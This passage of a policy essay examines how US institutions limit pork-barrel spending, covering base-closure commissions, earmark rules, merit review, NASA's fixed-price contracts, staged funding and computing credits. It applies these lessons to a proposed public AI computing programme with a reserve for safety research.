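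The base-closure procedure stops members from trading votes over individual bases. Most members have no base on the list and so no local reason to reject it. The president can also veto a resolution rejecting the list, so opponents would usually need two thirds of each chamber. In October 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list, though the 85 could still tell voters at home that they had tried to stop the closures.

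GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) lists the major closures in each round, and GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) compares the expected costs with what the Department of Defense had spent by September 2020.

| Round | Major closures | Commission's cost estimate ($ billion) | Spent by 2020 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 1991 | 26 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| 1993 | 28 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
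| 1995 | 27 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 2005 | 24 | 21.0 | 35.9 |
| Total, including $0.4 billion not tied to a round | 121 | 43.0 | 64.5 |

The Defense Department puts the savings from all five rounds of base closures at $12 billion a year. GAO considers that figure outdated, and the department admits that its records of the original calculations are incomplete. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) gives $13.8 billion, after adjusting the Pentagon's estimate for inflation and cleanup costs. The savings are probably real, since the government no longer runs those bases, but nobody knows how large they are. If $12 billion is roughly right, the first four rounds repaid their costs in under four years, while the 2005 round took more than nine.

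*The Impact of Political Factors on Military Base Closures* found no evidence that politics influenced the 2005 closures. That is encouraging, although a study of a single round could easily miss a modest effect.

Congress has authorized no round of base closures since 2005, in large part because of that year's round. The earlier rounds mainly cut surplus bases as the Cold War ended. In 2005 the Defense Department also used the process to reorganize its forces and put up new buildings, and one-time costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion. It bundled many moves into single recommendations, which hid the cost of each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, many observers think the unexpected costs reduced support for another round, and Congress has regularly forbidden the department to spend money even on planning one.

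The department also had trouble proving that it needed another round. It requested one every year from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2018 and estimated in 2017 that 19 percent of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to rely on. By 2025 the Army was reporting a shortage of space about as large as its surplus.

Without a commission, members of Congress have gone back to defending sites directly. A House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would reverse planned closures or cuts at 41 military hospitals and clinics, according to the Military Officers Association of America's *NDAA Draft Would Reverse Planned Cuts, Closures at 41 Military Hospitals*.

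Opponents can also stop a commission before it starts work. In 2018 Congress created one for veterans' hospitals and required the Senate to confirm its members. The Department of Veterans Affairs published 1,433 recommendations in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed anyone. Three months later, twelve senators from both parties announced that they opposed continuing the process, and *Thune, Rounds, Colleagues Announce End of VA AIR Commission* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2022) describes their statement as ending it. According to GAO, they objected that the plans would not strengthen the department's facilities. Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi similarly held up the nomination of the 2005 base-closure commission's chairman, and President Bush had to appoint the members while the Senate was in recess. It seems wise to appoint members before anyone knows which places will lose.

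A commission could choose sites for public AI computers, using criteria such as how soon a site can supply full power and what each processor-hour would cost. But the method is weaker for construction than for closing facilities, where the commission's list takes effect if Congress does nothing. Construction requires Congress to appropriate money, and appropriators can refuse to fund a list that leaves out their states. Congress would therefore have to provide the money before the commission named the sites.

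The government doesn't use commissions to place new bases either. *Trump Pentagon launches competition for America's next great military base* (Chu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon invited governors to compete for a base housing up to 25,000 service members. That competition sounds much more like the contest for the Super Collider.

### Merit review and the earmark rules

Merit review makes it harder to favour a particular applicant because outside experts judge the proposals. A legislator who wants to help one university has to do so indirectly, and Hegde's estimate suggests that such indirect help shifts only about 5 percent of NIH money.

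The method fails when someone has already restricted who can compete, as the Department of Energy did by requiring every second-phase Genesis team to include a national laboratory. It also tends to favour established universities, which gives legislators from other places a reason to want earmarks.

The House and Senate added earmark disclosure requirements to their rules in 2007 and stopped earmarking in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Earmark Disclosure Rules in the House* (2026). During the moratorium, members still wrote to and phoned agencies about local projects, which left less of a public record than earmarks do. Congress brought earmarks back in 2021 with new limits.

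The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Reforms and Regulations for Congressionally Directed Spending in Fiscal Year 2027* caps earmarks at 1 percent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year. The rules bar for-profit recipients and require senators to publish their requests and certify that neither they nor their immediate families have a financial interest. The full list must be public for at least 48 hours before the Senate takes up the bill, and GAO audits a sample of projects afterwards.

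House Republicans adopted a stricter cap of 0.5 percent for fiscal 2024 and banned earmarks from three bills, including the defence bill, according to Roll Call's *House GOP appropriators unveil tighter earmark rules* (2023). House members must also tie each project to a federal authorization law, as the *Community Project Funding Guidance* from Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office explains.

The caps seem to have kept total earmark spending fairly steady. It was $15.3 billion in fiscal 2023 and more than $15.7 billion in fiscal 2026, when members secured over 8,400 projects (Picon, 2026, *Lawmakers rake in earmarks for water, energy projects*).

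The rules have had much less effect on who gets the money. Disclosure lets outsiders measure the advantage one party or member has, but doesn't prevent it. The House committee's fiscal 2027 bills contain $8.2 billion in earmarks, and its chair, Tom Cole, has the most, with $188.4 million. Republicans have 39 percent of the projects but 59 percent of the money, according to a CQ Roll Call tally in the Miami Herald. The average Republican project is therefore worth about $1.9 million and the average Democratic one about $0.8 million.

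Pork-barrel spending is hard even to measure. The National Taxpayers Union's *Tracking Congress's FY2026 Earmarks* criticises committees for publishing their lists in separate documents with inconsistent formats. Citizens Against Government Waste's *2026 Congressional Pig Book* (2026) counts $23.7 billion for fiscal 2026, about 50% more than the usual figure. The group probably includes additions to programmes, especially in defence, that Congress does not class as earmarks. Such additions are an obvious way around the rules, and a company can benefit from them.

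A cap on earmarks in each account would protect AI research better. A 5 percent cap on NIST's main research account would have limited its earmarks to about $62 million in fiscal 2026, instead of $405 million. But Congress might then have spent less on NIST, since the members who wanted earmarks had no particular reason to fund its laboratories.

### Protecting research money from the president

Rules that keep legislators away from grants give the executive branch more control over them, and presidents can steer money too. President Trump's August 2025 order weakened the position of grant reviewers. By June 2026, the White House was putting political appointees in charge of approving federal grants, while its budget director, Russell Vought, said the new rules would protect earmarks. Both June 2026 developments come from Politico headlines that fedbudgetguy collected in *CONGRESSIONALLY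 DIRECTED SPENDING (EARMARKS) EXPLAINED*.

If Vought's assurance holds, an earmark is now safer than a grant won in open competition. A university with an excellent proposal would have good reason to ask its senator for an earmark instead, so presidential control of grants could increase the demand for pork in Congress.

A president can also withhold money, as Nixon did with the nuclear rocket, but Congress restricted this in 1974. A president who asks Congress to cancel spending may now withhold the money for 45 days, and must then release it unless Congress agrees. In August 2025 the administration asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year. On research funding, the Stand Up for Science Foundation links to an October 2026 Chemical & Engineering News report about NSF withholding $1 billion.

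The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves its largest projects, was supposed to give the agency some independence. Its 24 appointed members serve staggered six-year terms, so a president cannot replace them all in four years by filling vacancies alone. The administration has dismissed the entire board, and fixed terms are little protection if a president can end them early. The Senate's fiscal 2027 draft expresses alarm at the dismissals and keeps the board's budget at $5 million.

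The Senate draft would also require NSF to publish funding opportunities on time. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the draft notes that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to NSF's research divisions. This suggests putting the most important protections in the law itself rather than in an explanatory statement. Congress could set a minimum sum for a programme and a deadline for awarding it. It could require the agency to publish the reviewers' ranking and explain any departure in writing, which would also expose favours to legislators.

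Under these rules, an agency with a fixed sum and a deadline may have to fund weak proposals. That risk may be worth taking for AI safety research, because an administration that removed "safety" from CAISI's name might otherwise be slow to fund work described as safety research.

### NASA's commercial cargo and crew programmes

Contracts can limit waste after the government has chosen a recipient. Under a fixed-price contract with milestones, a company receives an agreed sum each time it passes an agreed test, and pays for overruns itself. It therefore has little reason to hire more expensive suppliers in politically useful districts.

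NASA began using this method in 2006 to develop cargo ships for the space station. It offered $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended that agreement in 2007, after paying $32 million. NASA then brought in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. NASA had paid these two companies $684 million for development, and the companies had invested more than that themselves.

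NASA's cost model suggested that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's usual way would have cost almost $4 billion. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million. A model is weak evidence of what NASA would have paid, but the estimate could be several times too high and still exceed SpaceX's figure.

Having two suppliers gave NASA some protection from accidents, though not enough. Orbital's rocket exploded in October 2014, and a SpaceX rocket broke up in June 2015. For the next five months neither company could deliver cargo, and the station depended on Russian and Japanese ships.

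In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX first carried a crew in May 2020, about three years late. Boeing's first flight with a crew, in June 2024, had thruster failures and helium leaks. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on its Starliner capsule. Taxpayers would probably have paid that amount under a cost-plus contract like the one for the SLS upper stage. But the price was not completely fixed. NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287 million, partly to keep it as a second supplier.

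The crew programme had much less support in Congress than SLS. NASA requested $850 million for it in fiscal 2012, and Congress enacted $406 million. SpaceX made much of its hardware itself in California, so relatively few districts had a share of the work. In 2012 House appropriators pressed NASA to choose one company quickly. If NASA had chosen Boeing, a natural choice given its long experience of human spaceflight, it would have gone years longer without an American crew capsule.

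NASA could use these contracts because it knew what result it wanted and could test for it. The basic technology was also old enough for companies to estimate their costs. SpaceX could sell launches to other customers too. Companies without such customers may withdraw, as Collins Aerospace did in 2024 from a fixed-price programme for new spacesuits.

Public AI computing probably suits this method better than spacecraft did. Several companies already sell processor-hours, and an agency could pay for those that meet a published performance test. But two suppliers would offer less protection if both relied on Nvidia for processors. Open-ended safety research suits the method poorly because nobody can specify the result in advance. CAISI could still use fixed-price contracts to buy tools, such as a secure system for testing unreleased models.

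### Staged funding, expiry dates and separate budgets

Under staged funding, an agency gets enough money for a first stage and may start the next only after the project passes tests set at the beginning. This prevents the early rush into construction that Cohen and Noll described. The agency should set the tests before it hires builders, because everyone employed on the project will have a reason to prefer easy ones.

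NSF's plan for an underground laboratory in a former South Dakota gold mine was stopped while it was still being designed. In December 2010, with the estimated cost at about $875 million, the National Science Board refused to pay for more design work. The mine could still be used for other projects, and the Department of Energy later adopted the site for the neutrino experiment that Fermilab is building.

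Tests work less well when the department running the project can exempt itself, because officials who want a project are poor judges of whether it is needed. If the unit cost of a major weapon rises 25 percent above its current baseline, the law requires the Pentagon to end the programme unless the secretary of defense certifies that it is essential and meets other conditions. The secretary nearly always does. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile, which may well be essential, even though its estimated cost had risen by 81 percent, to about $141 billion.

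The fiscal 2027 CJS draft uses milder measures. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, agencies must report overruns above 10 percent immediately and must not pay award fees to contractors whose work is rated below satisfactory. GAO would continue to review large NASA and NSF projects twice a year. The fee rule would have little effect where ratings are as generous as the one NASA gave Aerojet Rocketdyne.

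Frequent decisions about whether to continue funding can also end good projects. Cohen told Michaud that after oil prices fell and politicians lost interest in energy, funding for alternatives "dropped like a rock". Staged funding should therefore depend on the project's results, not on whether its subject is still in the news.

Congress can easily write expiry dates into law and then ignore them. In recent years it has appropriated around $500 billion a year for programmes whose authorizations had expired. But it has not renewed the power to hold base closure rounds, which expired in 2006. Expiry dates may mainly remove programmes with few defenders, including those that limit pork. A more practical expiry date for a public AI computer is the end of its processors' useful life, when the host could have to compete for the next machine.

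Cohen proposed separating the institutions that fund science from those that develop technology. Cohen told Michaud that the most specific trade-offs happen within each budget, so separate budgets would make it harder to cover overruns on technology projects with research money, as happened with the Shuttle and Clinch River.

NSF already follows part of this advice by paying for the construction of large facilities from a separate account. But it generally covers their operating costs from its research budget, so an expensive facility can still reduce the money available for grants. Even when the accounts are separate, Congress or a president can cut one to pay for the other. In its fiscal 2027 request, the Department of Energy put its new AI machines in a separate office and still proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget.

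### Computing credits

The government can avoid the contest over sites by giving researchers computing credits to spend with any approved provider, which could include public centres, university centres and companies. Since 2019, NSF has supported a small-scale version called CloudBank, which gives researchers access to several commercial clouds.

Credits suit researchers whose needs vary, but they are expensive for constant use. Suppose that owning a processor costs $60,000 over five years, including its share of the building, staff and electricity, and that a cloud company charges $3 an hour. Owning is cheaper if researchers use the processor for more than 20,000 hours, or about 46 percent of the time. A busy national machine should easily exceed that.

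The other risk is dependence on large cloud firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell well over half of the world's cloud computing. A research group that stores its data with one of them and builds software around its tools may find it costly to leave. Safety researchers have another problem, because these companies also develop AI systems or invest in firms that do. The companies' terms of service could restrict the tests that researchers want to run.

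A programme could require providers to let researchers move their data out free of charge, and it could keep at least one public machine as an alternative. It should also pay for cloud credits instead of relying on donations, which companies can pause, as some did with NAIRR. Even with paid credits, cloud companies would still have good reason to lobby for a bigger programme and for approval rules that university centres could not meet.

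### The devices compared

| Device | What it blocks | Record | Main weakness | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site commission | Vote trading over individual places | 121 major bases closed | Congress can refuse to start one or fund its list | Choosing sites for public machines |
| Merit review | Favours to particular applicants | Politics moved about 5 percent of NIH money | Appointees can overrule reviewers | Awarding grants and credits |
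| Earmark rules | Hidden or unlimited earmarks | Total fairly steady since fiscal 2023 | Senior members still get more | A cap on each research account |
| Minimum sums and deadlines in law | Withholding by a president | Administrations have found ways round the 1974 law | May force spending on weak proposals | Protecting safety research grants |
| Fixed-price milestones | Overruns at public expense | Two cargo ships and one reliable crew capsule | Needs a result that buyers can test | Buying processor-hours |
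| Staged funding | Building before testing | Stopped NSF's underground laboratory but rarely stops weapons | Judges may want the project | A small machine before a large one |
| Expiry dates | Automatic renewal | Congress often ignores them | Removes programmes with few defenders | A new competition for each machine |
| Separate budgets | Using research money for overruns | NSF has a construction account | Running costs still reach research | Keeping machines apart from grants |
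| Computing credits | The contest over sites | Small programmes only | Dependence on cloud firms | Time on any approved machine |

### A design for a public AI computing programme

Suppose Congress wants to spend $500 million on public AI computing over five years, and its leaders want to combine most of these rules and contracts.

| Part of the programme | $ million | How it awards the money |
|---|---|---|
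| Two machines | 300 | A commission picks the sites, and suppliers bid fixed prices |
| Computing credits | 150 | Merit review, with $30 million reserved for AI safety research |
| Support staff at 30 colleges | 30 | Competition among colleges without large computing centres |
| Outside tests, audits and closing costs | 20 | An office independent of the hosts |

At $3 an hour, the safety reserve would buy 10 million processor-hours, enough for about 70 projects that each use 64 processors for three months.

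For the machines, assume as before that each site has fixed costs of $10 million and each processor costs $50,000. The first stage costs $60 million and gives each site 400 processors. After a year, outside experts check whether each site has power for a full-size machine, whether its first-stage machine has run reliably and whether researchers want more time than that machine can offer. If both sites pass, the remaining $240 million brings each to 2,800 processors. If only one passes, it gets all the new processors. If neither passes, the government has spent $60 million on machines, and the remaining $240 million goes into credits.

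If Congress appropriates the whole sum before the commission names the sites, members from losing states can't easily block the second stage, as they might in an annual vote. But $240 million would then sit unspent for a year or more, and a president might withhold it or try to use it for something else. The law would need to set a date for the experts' report and require the agency to award the money within, say, 90 days of a pass. A determined administration might still miss the deadline, and the universities would then have to sue.

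Each choice also gives somebody less reason to support the bill.

| Choice | Support it may cost | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites instead of ten | Members from eight districts that would have had a machine | Vote before anyone knows the sites |
| Fixed prices | Contractors that prefer cost-plus, and districts that would have had subcontracts | Open the bidding to many firms |
| Merit review with published rankings | Members whose universities rarely win, and a president who wants control | Staff at smaller colleges |
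| Outside tests and a new competition after five years | The two hosts and their legislators | Let hosts compete again |
| Credits instead of a third machine | Members who want a building to open | Users in many districts |

If these remedies did not win enough votes, leaders could divide the $300 million among six sites instead of two. The extra fixed costs would reduce the total from 5,600 processors to 4,800, and the largest machine would have 800 processors instead of 2,800. Leaders who need to spread some money around would do better to fund the support staff at 30 colleges, which costs as much as 600 processors and leaves both large machines intact.

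Even if all 30 colleges and both machines were in different districts, only 32 House members would have a local project to defend. The bill needs 218 votes, so most of its supporters would have to want the research itself or something else in the package.
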